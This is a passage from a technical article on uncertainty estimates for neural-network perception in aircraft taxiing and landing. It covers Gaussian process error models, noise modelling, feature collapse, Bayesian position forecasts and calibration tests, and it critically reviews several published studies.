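
log *p*(*E*) = −½ *E*ᵀ*K*⁻¹*E* − ½ log |*K*| − (*n*/2) log 2π,

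where *K* is short for *K*(*X*, *X*) and |*K*| is its determinant. The part with *E* rewards a good fit, and the determinant penalises models flexible enough to fit almost anything. With *ℓ* kept at 1, the best *s* for the original errors of 0.2 m and 0.6 m is 0.43 m, close to the engineer's 0.5 m. For +3 m and −3 m it is 3.2 m. The deviation at *x* = 1 then becomes 1.9 m, and the chance of an error under 1 m drops to 40%.

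Fitting corrects the absurd result, but the fitted *s* applies to every input. If the network does badly at dawn and well at noon, and the samples cover both equally densely, the model's uncertainty is the same at both times. Because *s* is fitted to the errors from both, that uncertainty is too wide at noon and too narrow at dawn.

The length scale matters just as much. In the original example, raising *ℓ* from 1 to 3 cuts the deviation at *x* = 1 from 0.30 m to 0.04 m, and lowering it to 0.3 raises the deviation to 0.50 m. Rasmussen and Williams generated points from a process with a length scale of 1 and a noise deviation of 0.1, then fitted models with the length scale fixed at 0.3 and at 3. At 0.3, the best fit had almost no noise and a function that wiggled through the points. At 3, it had a slowly varying curve and a noise deviation of 0.89. The marginal likelihood was clearly higher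 for the true values, but the problem was easy because it had only one input and the model was correct. Data do not always settle the choice so easily. The 2019 paper omits the details of how its model was fitted.

### Noise

The worked example has no uncertainty at *x* = 0 and *x* = 2. Asaadi and colleagues accept this for the images on which they condition the process, and describe it as full confidence in the sensor's performance there. This is right for exactly the same image, because the network's weights are fixed. But the process receives a few features instead of the image, and two different images can have the same features but different errors. If the process is conditioned on both images and the model has no noise, *K* has two identical rows and therefore no inverse, so the formulas can't be computed.

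Near-duplicates are more dangerous because the formulas still return an answer. If the second image in the example moves from *x* = 2 to *x* = 0.1, with the errors still 0.2 m and 0.6 m, the function must climb 0.4 m in a tenth of a length scale, and it keeps climbing after that. At *x* = 1 the predicted error is 2.7 m with a deviation of 0.24 m, although the largest observed error is 0.6 m. Selecting well-separated samples by clustering makes such pairs less likely.

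The standard remedy is to assume that each observed error includes independent noise with variance *σ*², and so to replace *K* with *K* + *σ*²*I* in the formulas, where *I* is the identity matrix. With a noise standard deviation of 0.2 m, the prediction at *x* = 1 from the two near-duplicates becomes a sensible 0.31 m, with a standard deviation of 0.39 m. To predict the network's observed error on a new image, an engineer also has to add *σ*² to the variance, which raises the standard deviation to 0.44 m.

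Using one noise level for all conditions also makes the intervals too wide in some conditions and too narrow in others. If errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 m at noon and 0.6 m in fog, with equally many images of each, a single noise level fitted to both would be about 0.43 m. Its 95% interval would contain practically every error at noon but only 84% of those in fog. The average coverage would be 92%, close enough to 95% to hide the shortfall in fog, where coverage matters more.

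Potter, Moran and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Heteroskedastic Gaussian Process Models for Large Inhomogeneous Datasets*, let the noise variance depend on the input. Their method first fits the function assuming constant noise, then smooths the logarithms of the squared residuals (the gaps between the function and the observations) across the inputs. This gives an estimate of the noise variance at every input, which the method uses to refit the function, and the cycle repeats. Because the logarithm of a squared standard normal variable averages −1.27, the estimated variances would be too small by a factor of about 3.6 unless 1.27 is added back to the logarithms.

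In simulations, the method recovered the changing noise better than constant-noise models did and estimated the function itself with comparable accuracy. Large residuals at dawn also widen the intervals at dawn, which removes the worst consequence of a variance that ignores the observed errors. Unlike some earlier methods, Potter and colleagues' method does not rely on repeated observations at the same input for efficiency, so it suits a moving camera, which never records exactly the same features twice.

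Two obstacles remain to using the model for taxiing. The published version smooths the noise over one or two input dimensions, and a useful description of a runway image probably needs more. The model also treats the noise in different observations as independent, but glare on the lens can shift the errors in dozens of consecutive frames in the same direction. Under the independence assumption, those frames would look like strong evidence of a real pattern.

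### Cost

Exact calculation requires factorising *K*, which takes about *n*³/6 operations. Computing the variance for each new image then takes about *n*²/2 more. The 2019 experiment conditioned on 600 samples, so the factorisation took about 36 million operations and each prediction 180,000, which a laptop can do easily. With 100,000 images, less than three hours of taxiing at ten frames a second, the factorisation needs 1.7 × 10¹⁴ operations, and the matrix alone fills 80 gigabytes in standard double precision.

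In 2020 Asaadi and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process with an ensemble of decision trees, which predicts the aircraft's position directly. They said they did so because a Gaussian process is computationally demanding on high-dimensional data such as images. The amount of computation depends strongly on the number of samples used. Some versions of the Gaussian process also need less computation, and the 2019 paper had already suggested one family of them, sparse approximations, as a way forward.

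A sparse approximation summarises the data through *M* *inducing points*, chosen inputs whose function values stand in for the full set. This reduces the number of operations from the order of *n*³ to *nM*², where *n* is the number of data points. For 100,000 images and 500 inducing points, the reduction is a factor of 40,000. Titsias (2025) explains in *New Bounds for Sparse Variational Gaussian Processes* that with too few inducing points, the model underfits and tends to overestimate the noise.

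The cause is a penalty in the quantity that the fitting procedure maximises. Let *d*ᵢ be the part of the prior variance at sample *i* that the inducing points fail to capture. The older method subtracts *d*ᵢ/(2*σ*²) for each sample, which the fit can reduce by raising the noise variance *σ*². Titsias derives a smaller penalty, ½ log(1 + *d*ᵢ/*σ*²). Where the uncaptured variance is four times the noise variance, the penalty falls from 2 to 0.8. On several datasets, the new version reduced the bias in the fitted values and could also improve predictions, while the amount of computation stayed of the same order.

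Overestimating the noise makes an unfamiliar image harder to notice, even though it widens every interval and so may seem harmless for safety. In the worked example with a noise deviation of 0.2 m, the total deviation doubles from 0.27 m at *x* = 0 to 0.54 m at *x* = 6. If the fit puts the noise deviation at 0.6 m, the total rises only from 0.71 m to 0.78 m. A monitor for unfamiliar images should therefore use the variance before noise is added.

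Another approximation, named after the statistician Vecchia, predicts each error from a small number of neighbouring samples instead of all of them. For a fixed number of neighbours, the amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of images. Potter and colleagues use it for their large datasets. It is also useful for assurance, because an engineer can look up the training images used for a doubtful prediction and judge whether they resemble the new one.

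### When unlike images share features

More samples and better noise models cannot help if the features are misleading. If the network's layers map a foggy image that belongs at *x* = 6 to *x* = 0.1, the noise-free model in the worked example predicts an error of 0.22 m with a deviation of 5 cm. Asaadi and colleagues list as a weakness of their method that markedly different images can have similar features. In the extreme case, called *feature collapse*, a network maps distinct inputs to identical features.

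Collapse is a natural by-product of training because the taxiing network learns to output a position, and nothing in that task requires it to preserve the difference between fog and a clear view once it has computed that position. Jimenez and Katzfuss (2023), in *Vecchia Gaussian Process Ensembles on Internal Representations of Deep Neural Networks*, note that a closely related effect in classifiers tends to appear in the layers near the output. This is a reason to use the first fully connected layer, as the recipe does, rather than the last.

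*Deep kernel learning* trains the features for the purpose by putting a neural network inside the covariance function, *k*(*g*(*x*), *g*(*x*′)), and fitting the network's weights by marginal likelihood together with *s*, *ℓ* and the noise. Ober, Rasmussen and van der Wilk (2021), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, tested it on 200 points with a single input. The fitted function was jagged and behaved erratically outside the data, and it overfitted more than the same network trained in the ordinary way. The correlation between points was close to 1 everywhere. They argue that once the signal deviation is at its best value, the fit term in the marginal likelihood is always −*n*/2, so models differ only in the complexity penalty, which a flexible network lowers by correlating all the points. Training on small random batches reduced the problem, and a fully Bayesian treatment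 of the weights could avoid it.

The inventors of the method disagree. In *Response to Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, Wilson, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out that the best signal deviation depends on the data and on all the other parameters, so substituting it into the penalty makes the penalty depend on the fit to the data. They say that if the argument of Ober and colleagues held in general, even the squared exponential function would always end up with a huge length scale, and ordinary Gaussian process fits would look almost like straight lines.

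The algebra in the reply is right, but it only corrects the earlier explanation of the bad fits and doesn't show what causes them. A squared exponential function has one length scale, so it cannot correlate all the points without worsening the fit somewhere. A network with thousands of weights may be able to correlate them all and still fit well. Ober and colleagues had limited their warning to such heavily parameterised models, and Wilson and colleagues themselves write that estimation needs care.

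Wilson and colleagues also list training a network first and then freezing it as a form of deep kernel learning. The 2019 method is close to this, except that it models the network's errors instead of the positions. It has only a handful of parameters left to fit, so it largely avoids the overfitting that Ober and colleagues found. It is still subject to collapse because it uses whatever features the taxiing network learned.

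Preventing collapse means constraining the feature map *h* during training so that

*L*₁ *d*(*x*₁, *x*₂) ≤ |*h*(*x*₁) − *h*(*x*₂)| ≤ *L*₂ *d*(*x*₁, *x*₂)

for some positive *L*₁ and *L*₂, where *d* measures how different two images really are. The lower bound keeps unlike images apart, and the upper bound keeps similar ones together. The usual technique is *spectral normalisation*, which limits how far each layer's weights can stretch a vector. In networks whose layers add their input back to their output, it can help to satisfy both bounds. *Transformed Latent Variable Multi-Output Gaussian Processes* (2026) uses this kind of constraint because unconstrained deep kernels become overconfident on new data. For an aircraft builder, the constraint means retraining the perception network and repeating the evidence already collected for it.

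*Meta-Learning Theory-Informed Inductive Biases using Deep Kernel Gaussian Processes* (2025) speculates that a large fitted noise variance can mask collapsed uncertainty, so that training no longer pushes the network to keep its features apart. The intervals would then look reasonable on average but would not indicate which images are unfamiliar.

Jimenez and Katzfuss leave the trained network alone. They fit a separate Gaussian process to each of several hidden layers, on the reasoning that images which coincide in one layer usually differ in another. Each layer gives a mean *μ*ₖ and a variance *σ*ₖ², and weights *β*ₖ that add up to 1 combine them:

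1/*σ*² = Σ *β*ₖ/*σ*ₖ²,  *μ* = *σ*² Σ *β*ₖ*μ*ₖ/*σ*ₖ².

The combination cut the network's mean squared error from 0.065 to 0.018 in a small test where two groups of points were separate after the first layer but had merged by the last. On a pretrained chemistry model, it reduced the typical error in predicted solubility from 0.57 to 0.35 and added uncertainty estimates, which the model had lacked. The method requires the original training data, which a supplier may not provide.

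The way the model combines layers can hide its uncertainty about fog. For example, a late layer might produce the same features for fog as for a clear view, and so give 0.22 m with a standard deviation of 0.05 m. In an earlier layer, the same image might resemble nothing in the training data, giving 0 m with a deviation of 0.5 m. With equal weights, the combined answer is 0.22 m with a deviation of 0.07 m, which hides the earlier layer's high uncertainty. Jimenez and Katzfuss expect collapsed layers to lose influence, because training points with the same features but different answers increase the fitted noise in that layer. This works when training images collapse together, but a new kind of image with familiar features doesn't increase the noise, because it wasn't present during fitting. Using the largest deviation from any layer would preserve the warning but cause more false alarms.

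Choosing a single layer that has not collapsed is simpler. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (Jimenez and Katzfuss, 2025) does this for classifiers by measuring how much of the variation in each layer's features lies within classes. It treats a layer as collapsed if the share is below 20%, and picks the remaining layer that separates the classes best. In the paper's example, a network trained on cats and dogs labels a mouse as a cat, although an intermediate layer still separates the mouse from cats. The method requires no retraining, and it detected unfamiliar images at least as well as methods that modify training. Cross-track error is continuous and has no classes, so an engineer would first have to divide it into bands or find another measure of collapse.

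## Simulator experiments with a taxiing aircraft

In 2019 Asaadi and colleagues tested the Gaussian process on images from a commercial flight simulator. They used one airport, where the centrelines vary in quality and disappear in places, and taxied the aircraft under several software controllers and by hand, with a joystick and throttle. They used automated screen captures in place of wing camera images. For each image they stored the network's estimate of the cross-track error and the simulator's true value. They could set the weather (clear, overcast, foggy, low visibility or scattered clouds) and the time (7 am, noon, 2 pm or 6 pm), and kept a separate data set for each combination they used.

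### Predicting the network's error at noon

The researchers trained the network only on images from clear noons. They then ran it on 5,600 samples from clear and overcast noons, computed its errors, and conditioned the Gaussian process on 600 of them. Because these included errors from overcast weather, which the network had not seen in training, the Gaussian process was less likely to underestimate the network's errors.

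Asaadi and colleagues tested the error model on other samples from the same two environments. The true error was within one predicted standard deviation of the predicted mean for 68% of the samples and within two for 91%, compared with 68% and 95% for a normal distribution. Statisticians call agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies *calibration*. The team judged the process "reasonably accurate" in its training environment.

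That is fair for typical errors but generous for large ones, since 9% of the errors were outside the wider band and only about 5% should have been. Both published percentages would result, for example, if the errors were slightly less spread out than predicted (by a factor of 0.87) in 86% of frames and three times as spread out as predicted in the other 14%. Errors of more than four predicted deviations would then occur in 2.6% of frames, about 400 times as often as under a normal distribution (0.006%). The real errors may behave better than this, but the two percentages can't rule it out, and a safety requirement is mostly about large errors.

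There is also some doubt about the 91% itself, because consecutive camera frames are nearly the same picture. If the correlation between one sample and the next is *ρ* and fades steadily with distance, *n* samples carry about as much information about an average as

*n*_eff = *n*(1 − *ρ*)/(1 + *ρ*)

independent ones. Suppose the test used the remaining 5,000 samples in order, and that whether one error falls inside its band has a correlation of 0.96 with whether the next one does. The test then amounts to about 100 independent samples. Its margin of error is almost 6 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for 5,000 independent samples. The true share inside the band could be 95%, as it should be, or as low as 85%. The paper reports no correlations, so we can't say where in that range the truth lies.

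The similarity of neighbouring frames also makes the test easier. If the 600 known samples had been spread evenly through 5,600 consecutive frames, no test frame would have been more than five frames from a known sample. Holding out a whole taxi run for testing would have made the test harder and closer to actual use.

### The first 350 frames

Asaadi and colleagues also plotted one run of about 1,200 samples, steered by a software controller in clear weather at noon. Over about the first 350 samples, the predicted standard deviation was abnormally large, and some true errors fell outside even the widened band of two standard deviations. After that, the predicted errors matched the true ones well.

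They hypothesize that the large deviations occurred because the 600 known samples included too few from that part of the environment. Adding samples from the start of the run would test this directly, but the paper reports no such test.

The hypothesis explains the misses less well, since a distribution that widens in a gap should widen enough to include the errors there. This may be because the signal deviation *s* caps the standard deviation. With an *s* of 0.5 m and a predicted mean near zero, the two-deviation band could not extend past about 1 m, so an error of 1.5 m would fall outside it however unfamiliar the image was.

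An average over many frames can hide a long stretch in which the band contains too few of the errors. A run would also average 91% if the band contained 75% of the errors in the first 350 frames and 97.6% in the remaining 850. Errors outside the band are much worse for an aircraft when they are concentrated in one stretch than when they are scattered through the run.

The researchers then compared the predicted standard deviations at noon with those in two environments new to both the network and the error model: fog at noon and clear weather at 6 pm. In both, the distribution had shifted noticeably toward larger deviations. Asaadi and colleagues took this as a sign of dataset shift and concluded that neither the network nor the Gaussian process could be trusted there. As a simple alarm, they treated anything above the two-deviation bound of the noon distribution as abnormal. They called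 for a more thorough study of this indicator.

For fog and 6 pm, the paper reports the size of the predicted deviations but not how often the true errors fell within them, although the simulator supplied the true values. The result therefore shows that the error model predicted wider distributions for these unfamiliar images, but not that they were wide enough. The alarm also went off for the first 350 frames in clear weather at noon, so it responds to gaps in the error model's own samples as well as to new weather.

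Unfamiliar images can be safer than familiar ones. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) describes a taxiing network that made errors because of a runway marking. At night the errors shrank as the researchers dimmed the marking, and an aircraft taxied successfully when the marking was not visible. An alarm based on daytime images would probably have flagged the night frames, where the network did better, and accepted the daytime frames with the misleading marking.

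### A model of the whole aircraft

To get the probability that the aircraft stays within 2 m of the centreline, Asaadi and colleagues turned in 2020 to a *dynamic Bayesian network*, which repeats the same set of uncertain variables at every time step and links each step to the next. They used these variables:

| Variable | Observed in operation? | Possible states |
|---|---|---|
| True cross-track error | No | Nine: seven between −2 m and +2 m, and one beyond the limit on each side |
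| Estimated cross-track error | Yes | Six, with boundaries at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 m |
| Estimated heading error | Yes | Three, with boundaries at −3 and +3 degrees |
| Outlier detected in the image | Yes | Yes or no |
| Camera image | Yes | Pixel values scaled to between 0 and 1 |

The true cross-track error at each step depends on the true error at the previous step, because an aircraft can't jump sideways. It also depends on the neural network's previous estimates of cross-track error and heading error, because the controller used them to steer. The current image and the outlier detector provide further evidence about where the aircraft is.

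A table of probabilities describes how the aircraft moves. Each of its 162 rows (9 × 6 × 3) covers one combination of true error, estimated error and estimated heading, and gives the probabilities of the nine possible positions one step later. The researchers estimated these probabilities from simulated taxi runs at constant speed. They started with equal probabilities in every row, so the rows for combinations that never occurred in the data stay that way. They regard this as an advantage because the model then gives a wide distribution where it has no data.

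Asaadi and colleagues kept the states coarse partly to limit computation, which loses information that matters for steering. An aircraft pointing 2.9 degrees toward the centreline and one pointing 2.9 degrees away from it are in the same heading state. At 25 knots, each would move about 1.3 m sideways in two seconds, one toward the centreline and the other away from it. The links also reach back only one step, although the controller's integral term depends on errors accumulated over the whole run. They found that their simplifying assumptions did not noticeably harm the model's performance.

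A Kalman filter is the usual tool for tracking a position from noisy measurements. The paper describes it as a special case of a dynamic Bayesian network, in which sensor errors are assumed to average zero and have the same spread for every output. A vision network violates the first assumption if it errs to one side in overcast weather, and the second if it does worse in fog.

### Decision trees in place of the Gaussian process

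The researchers used a forest of 280 decision trees to turn each image into a probability distribution over positions, because a Gaussian process needed too much computation for images. A decision tree sorts images into groups with a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether a certain pixel is brighter than some level. If 8 of the 10 training images in a group came from the centremost position state, the tree gives that state a probability of 80% for any new image in the group. The forest combines the probabilities from all its trees, whose errors partly cancel if the trees are different enough.

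The training procedure chooses tests that make the groups as pure as possible, as measured by the Gini index,

*G* = 1 − Σ *p*ₖ²,

where *p*ₖ is the share of the group's images in state *k*. It is zero if all of them share one state, and 0.32 for a group split 8 to 2. The researchers required at least 10 training images in each final group and drew random samples of 100 data points to build the trees, trading accuracy against computing resources.

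The Gaussian process predicted the neural network's error, but the forest that replaced it estimates the aircraft's position directly from the image, without using the network's current estimate. The forest is in effect a second perception system. This can be useful because two different methods may make different mistakes, but the forest's output does not measure the neural network's accuracy.

A forest's uncertainty also does not automatically grow far from the data, as a Gaussian process's does. Even an unfamiliar image ends up in some final group, and most of the trees may happen to agree about it. The outlier detector therefore matters more than it would have in 2019. Asaadi and colleagues added it because the earlier experiment had shown that the network was susceptible to outlier images, but they do not explain in the 2020 paper how it works or how often it is right.

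### The two-second forecast

The same table that links one step to the next can predict several steps ahead. If *p*ₜ(*i*) is the probability that the aircraft is in position state *i* at step *t*, and *T*(*j* | *i*) is the probability of moving from state *i* to state *j* given the network's latest estimates, then

*p*ₜ₊₁(*j*) = Σᵢ *T*(*j* | *i*) *p*ₜ(*i*).

A simplified example has three zones: near the centreline, close to the limit, and beyond it. The aircraft's current probabilities of being in these zones are 70%, 25% and 5%. In each step, an aircraft near the centreline has a 10% chance of moving close to the limit. An aircraft close to the limit has a 15% chance of returning to the zone near the centreline and a 10% chance of crossing the limit. An aircraft beyond the limit has a 10% chance of coming back inside, close to the limit. The probability of being beyond the limit is 7% after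 one step, 11% after three and 15% after six. New images would normally correct the forecast between steps.

Asaadi and colleagues forecast six steps of 0.33 seconds, or about two seconds. They based this on the time the aircraft would take to leave the runway sideways after crossing the 2 m limit, given the runway's dimensions and the maximum taxi speed. On a runway 30 m wide, an aircraft at 25 knots would have to point about 31 degrees away from the centreline to cover the remaining 13 m in two seconds. At five degrees, it would take nearly 12 seconds. With those figures, a two-second forecast suits a sharp swerve but would show only the beginning of a slow drift.

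Two seconds is also little time to stop. An aircraft braking at 3 m/s² needs more than four seconds and about 28 m to stop from 25 knots. From half that speed it needs about 7 m, so slowing down early leaves much more room if it has to stop later.

### The 30% rule and its commands

At the moment shown in the paper's example, the model gives a probability of about 95% that the aircraft is within 2 m of the centreline. The most probable position state contains the true position. The researchers calculated the same measure for a tighter limit of 1.43 m, which their industrial partners wanted for integration into the aircraft.

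Under the 30% rule, the claim that the aircraft is within its limit no longer holds once

Pr(|true cross-track error| ≥ 2 m) ≥ 0.3.

An aircraft therefore keeps its assurance claim even with a 29% chance of being more than 2 m off the line. This is tolerable only because the pavement extends well past 2 m.

The rule has a less obvious weakness, which comes from how the model divides positions into nine states. Without useful data, the model tends toward equal probabilities for all nine. Two of them are beyond the limit, so the probability of a violation would be 2/9, or 22%. This is below the threshold, so the claim would still hold even though the model had no useful data on where the aircraft was. On a runway 30 m wide, spreading the probability evenly over metres instead of states would give 26/30, or 87%. A separate rule for very wide distributions or detected outliers would remove this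 weakness. The paper describes no such rule, although the software that chose the aircraft's response could have had one.

That software, a *contingency management system*, translated the assurance measure into one of three commands: continue, slow down or stop. It used the thresholds and a simple model of how likely a runway excursion was, given the measure and the aircraft's current state. The researchers also built a display of the measure for the safety observers on the crew.

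In 2023, Denney and colleagues showed a later version of this display, which combined the position forecast, the probability of a violation, the outlier detection result and the chosen command. Their examples include a runway intersection without a centreline, an obscured centreline, shadows, and an aircraft veering off the line. Much the same conditions caused trouble for Boeing's TaxiNet, and the example system in the 2023 slides is also called TaxiNet, so the 2020 aircraft was probably related to Boeing's. The slides illustrate how the display responds but give no error rates.

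### Catching violations of the 2 m limit

To check the model, Asaadi and colleagues converted its output for each image into a yes-or-no answer on whether the aircraft was within the limit, then compared that answer with the true position. A yes counts as a positive. *Sensitivity* is the share of images taken within the limit that the model correctly classifies as within it. *Specificity* is the share of images taken beyond the limit that it correctly classifies as beyond it. Low sensitivity causes needless stops, but low specificity is more dangerous because the aircraft can be past its limit without any warning.

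They scored the original system in the same way, counting a violation whenever the neural network's own estimate reached 2 m. They used two versions of the network, one trained on clear and overcast afternoons and the other on clear weather, and tested at times and in weather that were new to both the network and the model:

| Network's training | Test environment | Original system: sensitivity | Original system: specificity | Model: sensitivity | Model: specificity |
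|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and overcast afternoons | Clear at 07:30am | 0.85 | 0.95 | 1 | 1 |
| Clear and overcast afternoons | Clear at 10:15am | 0.83 | 0.87 | 1 | 1 |
| Clear and overcast afternoons | Overcast at 07:30am | 0.87 | 0.85 | 1 | 1 |
| Clear weather | Overcast at 12:15pm | 1 | 0.01 | 0.8 | 0.99 |
| Clear weather | Clear at 11:45am | 1 | 0.2 | 0.98 | 0.8 |

The overcast test at 12:15pm shows the biggest difference. Of every 100 images taken beyond the limit, the original system recognised one and the model recognised 99. A broken sensor that always reported "0 m" would have a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0, almost the same as the original system. The researchers suspect that the network's estimates were biased in these conditions. The network also missed 80% of the violations on a clear day at 11:45am, even though it was trained in clear weather, so the weather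 label alone did not predict when it would fail.

The model's improvement at 12:15pm came with a lower sensitivity, 0.8 compared with the original system's 1. If the aircraft were beyond the limit in 1% of 10,000 frames, the model would catch 99 of the 100 violations but also raise false alarms in 1,980 of the other 9,900 frames. Only about one alarm in 21 would be real. An aircraft that stopped at every alarm would make little progress, which is presumably one reason for having a command to slow down.

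The comparison also favours the model because of where the alarm thresholds are set. The model raises an alarm at a 30% chance of a violation, while the original system raises one only when its estimate reaches 2 m. Lowering that threshold to 1.5 m would catch at least as many violations and cause at least as many false alarms. Varying both thresholds and plotting the results would show how much of the model's advantage comes from the choice of threshold. The model would probably still do better in the three environments where it scored 1 on both measures.

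Those perfect scores are hard to interpret because the paper doesn't give the number of violations in each test. If a test contained 20 independent violations and the model caught them all, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. The violations are also unlikely to be independent. At ten frames a second, an aircraft that strays beyond 2 m for five seconds produces 50 frames from a single excursion. The number of separate excursions would therefore be more informative than the number of images.

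Correlated frames can distort the model's estimates as well as mislead the people testing it. The model treats the forest's errors on successive images as independent, so when a shadow causes errors over several frames, each frame counts as fresh evidence. If five nearly identical frames each favour the wrong position by odds of two to one, together they favour it by 32 to one, before allowing for the aircraft's movement. The odds rise this much even though the last four frames add almost no new information.

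### What the two systems have in common

The researchers built the model from about 37,000 images. They had no access to the network's training images, so they drew their own from the same simulator and collection of environments. Using separate images prevents the model from simply memorising the network's training set, but it does not make the model's failures independent of the network's, because both receive the same camera frame in operation.

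The probability that both miss a violation is

Pr(both miss) = Pr(network misses) × Pr(model misses | network misses).

If each system misses one violation in 1,000, both miss the same violation one time in a million if the misses are independent, but one time in 1,000 if the same obscured centreline causes them all. The published table gives only separate miss rates, not how often both systems miss the same violation, so we can't tell how much protection the pair provides. At 12:15pm in overcast weather the overlap can't be large, since the model missed only 1% of violations in total, but the table doesn't rule out a large overlap for rarer failures.

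### Failures that a few environments can miss

Denney and Pai later used one lateral excursion per million taxi operations as an illustrative safety target for this kind of aircraft. If the 37,000 images were 0.33 seconds apart, like the model's time steps, they would cover about 3.4 hours, or 41 taxi runs of five minutes each. Such a data set can reveal frequent mistakes, but it contains almost no information about an event that happens once in a million runs, so a model fitted to it can only extrapolate to events that rare.

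The conditions simulated matter as much as the number of simulations. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020) describes 400 random simulations of a taxiing controller, 100 in each of four cloud conditions. The aircraft started up to 5 m off the centreline and up to 20 degrees off its heading, between 9am and 3pm. After 20 seconds it was 0.29 m from the line on average, and never more than about 1 m. The paper nevertheless warns that success in nominal conditions doesn't guarantee correct control, because real taxiways have skid marks, reflective puddles and spots of paint.

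Fremont and colleagues tested TaxiNet under a wider range of conditions and got very different results. They varied the time from 6am to 6pm, the clouds and the rain, and started the aircraft up to 8 m off the line and up to 30 degrees off its heading. In each 30-second run, the aircraft had 10 seconds to get within 1.5 m of the line and then had to stay there. It succeeded in only 55.2% of about 4,000 runs and left the runway in 9.1%. These percentages don't estimate how often an aircraft would fail in service, since few taxi runs begin 8 m off the line at a 30-degree angle. But the failing runs succeeded when the aircraft was given true position data, so the starts were difficult but not impossible to recover from.

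Retraining on an equally large set of more varied images raised the success rate to 82% and cut departures from the runway to 3.9%. Spreading the training conditions evenly instead of drawing them at random gave a success rate of 83% and cut departures to 0.6%. The same number of images can thus give very different results depending on how well they cover the conditions. An error model or a forest also needs this coverage, and the first 350 frames in 2019 suggest what can happen without it. In 2020 Asaadi and colleagues named getting enough useful data as one of their main challenges and proposed specifying the training data more systematically, including deliberately disturbed images.

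### From screen captures to cameras

None of these experiments used a real camera. Screen captures lack the effects of lens dirt, vibration and exposure that lags when the aircraft turns toward the sun, unless someone adds them. More simulated runs reduce the statistical uncertainty about performance in the simulator, but they can't show how much the errors change with real images.

Newer work, still in simulation, has improved the tests of calibration. In *Filtering Framework for Aircraft Localization During Taxiing Using Semantic Segmentation*, Prince, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) estimate an aircraft's position anywhere on the airport surface, not only its distance from a line. A network labels the pavement, centrelines and hold-short lines (where an aircraft must wait before entering a runway) in each image. A filter then compares these labels with those expected from a map at different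 positions. On 60 simulated test trajectories, the median error was 0.07 m cross-track and 1.95 m along the direction of travel.

They also measured calibration at every confidence level *p*, not just at one and two standard deviations, using the *expected calibration error*

ECE = ∫₀¹ |*p̂*(*p*) − *p*| d*p*,

where *p̂*(*p*) is the share of true positions inside the region that should contain a share *p*. The result was 0.045 after a correction based on the Student-t distribution, whose tails can be heavier than the normal distribution's. Such tails are what the 68% and 91% of 2019 seem to call for. An average gap of 4.5 percentage points is good for a tracking system, but it reveals little about the rare errors, because the region beyond 99.9% makes up only a thousandth of the integral.

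The experiments of 2019 and 2020 produced distributions, and in 2019 these were compared with observed errors. Prince and colleagues overlook this work when they write that all existing vision-based taxiing systems give only point estimates. Their narrower claim, that nobody had provided calibrated estimates of an aircraft's absolute position while taxiing, is consistent with the experiments, which estimated only the distance from the centreline.

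Boeing (2025) describes taxi tests at a NASA facility in California in which a single-engine Cessna Caravan taxied on a runway while the pilots mostly kept their hands off the controls. Engineers in a trailer sent the aircraft digital taxi instructions, and an experimental system combined these with sensor data to steer. According to Warwick's *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety*, the automated taxiing relied on machine learning, and the demonstrations were part of a project with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency to work out regulatory requirements. Boeing was still analysing the data when it published its account, which contains no figures for position error or calibration.

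## Tests of uncertainty estimates on landing images

Several recent studies test uncertainty estimates on landing instead of taxiing. The images show the runway from up to 6 km away, and the software usually works in three stages. A detector draws a box around the runway, and a second network finds known points inside the box, such as the runway's four corners. A geometric calculation, which needs no learning, then turns these points into the aircraft's *pose* (its position and orientation). Surveys supply the corners' real coordinates, so a computer can search for the pose that would make the corners appear where the network found them in the image.

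The taxiing network estimated a distance in metres directly from an image, and Asaadi and colleagues modelled its errors separately. A landing network locates the four corners of the runway in the image, so its errors are in pixels, and it can learn to estimate their size itself. The corners must also fit the runway's known dimensions, which allows a check that is impossible for a single distance.

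### Predicting a distribution for each corner

Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, built a network that outputs a normal distribution for the horizontal and vertical position of each corner. They started from standard pretrained convolutional networks. Such a network typically reduces a crop of 224 by 224 pixels to a coarse grid, for example 7 by 7. A small added layer gives every grid cell a score *h* for each corner. An operation called the *soft argmax* turns the scores into weights and averages the cells' positions *x*:

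*w*ᵢ = exp(*h*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*h*ⱼ),  *x̂* = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ.

If two neighbouring cells are 37 pixels apart and have weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the estimate lies about 15 pixels from the first. The estimate can therefore have a much finer resolution than the grid. A second added layer outputs the standard deviations.

Nobody can label a training image with the correct uncertainty, so the network has to learn it from its own errors. For an error *e* and a predicted standard deviation *σ*, the loss function is the negative log-likelihood, which up to a constant is

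*e*²/(2*σ*²) + log *σ*.

The first term penalises errors, more heavily when *σ* is small, and the second penalises a large *σ*. The average loss is lowest when *σ* matches the true size of the errors. For example, if the errors on a certain kind of image have a root-mean-square size of 1 pixel, the average loss is 1.31 when the network predicts a *σ* of 0.5 pixels, 0.50 when it predicts 1 pixel, and 0.82 when it predicts 2.

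The formula printed in the paper gives the second term twice this weight. Minimising that version would make the deviations about 30% too small, so they would need a 41% increase to correct them. The trained network needed a correction of only about 20%, so the formula is probably a misprint.

### Measuring calibration and sharpness

The landing studies test calibration at many confidence levels, as Prince and colleagues did for taxiing. If the uncertainty estimates are well calibrated, a plot of observed against stated coverage follows the diagonal. The *average coverage error* is the average gap between observed and stated coverage.

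A network can have a perfect calibration curve and still be of little use. If it predicted a standard deviation of 5 pixels for every image and its errors had that spread overall, it would be calibrated but would never distinguish a good image from a bad one. Researchers therefore also measure *sharpness*, which is how narrow the predicted distributions are. Valentin and colleagues measure it with the predicted standard deviation.

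Klushyn, Rivero Sesma and colleagues (2026), in *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions*, add a test of whether the predicted deviations are right at every size. They sort the predictions by predicted variance and divide them into *B* equal groups. In each group they compare the predicted deviation *v* with the root-mean-square error *r*:

ENCE = (1/*B*) Σ |*r*_b − *v*_b| / *v*_b.

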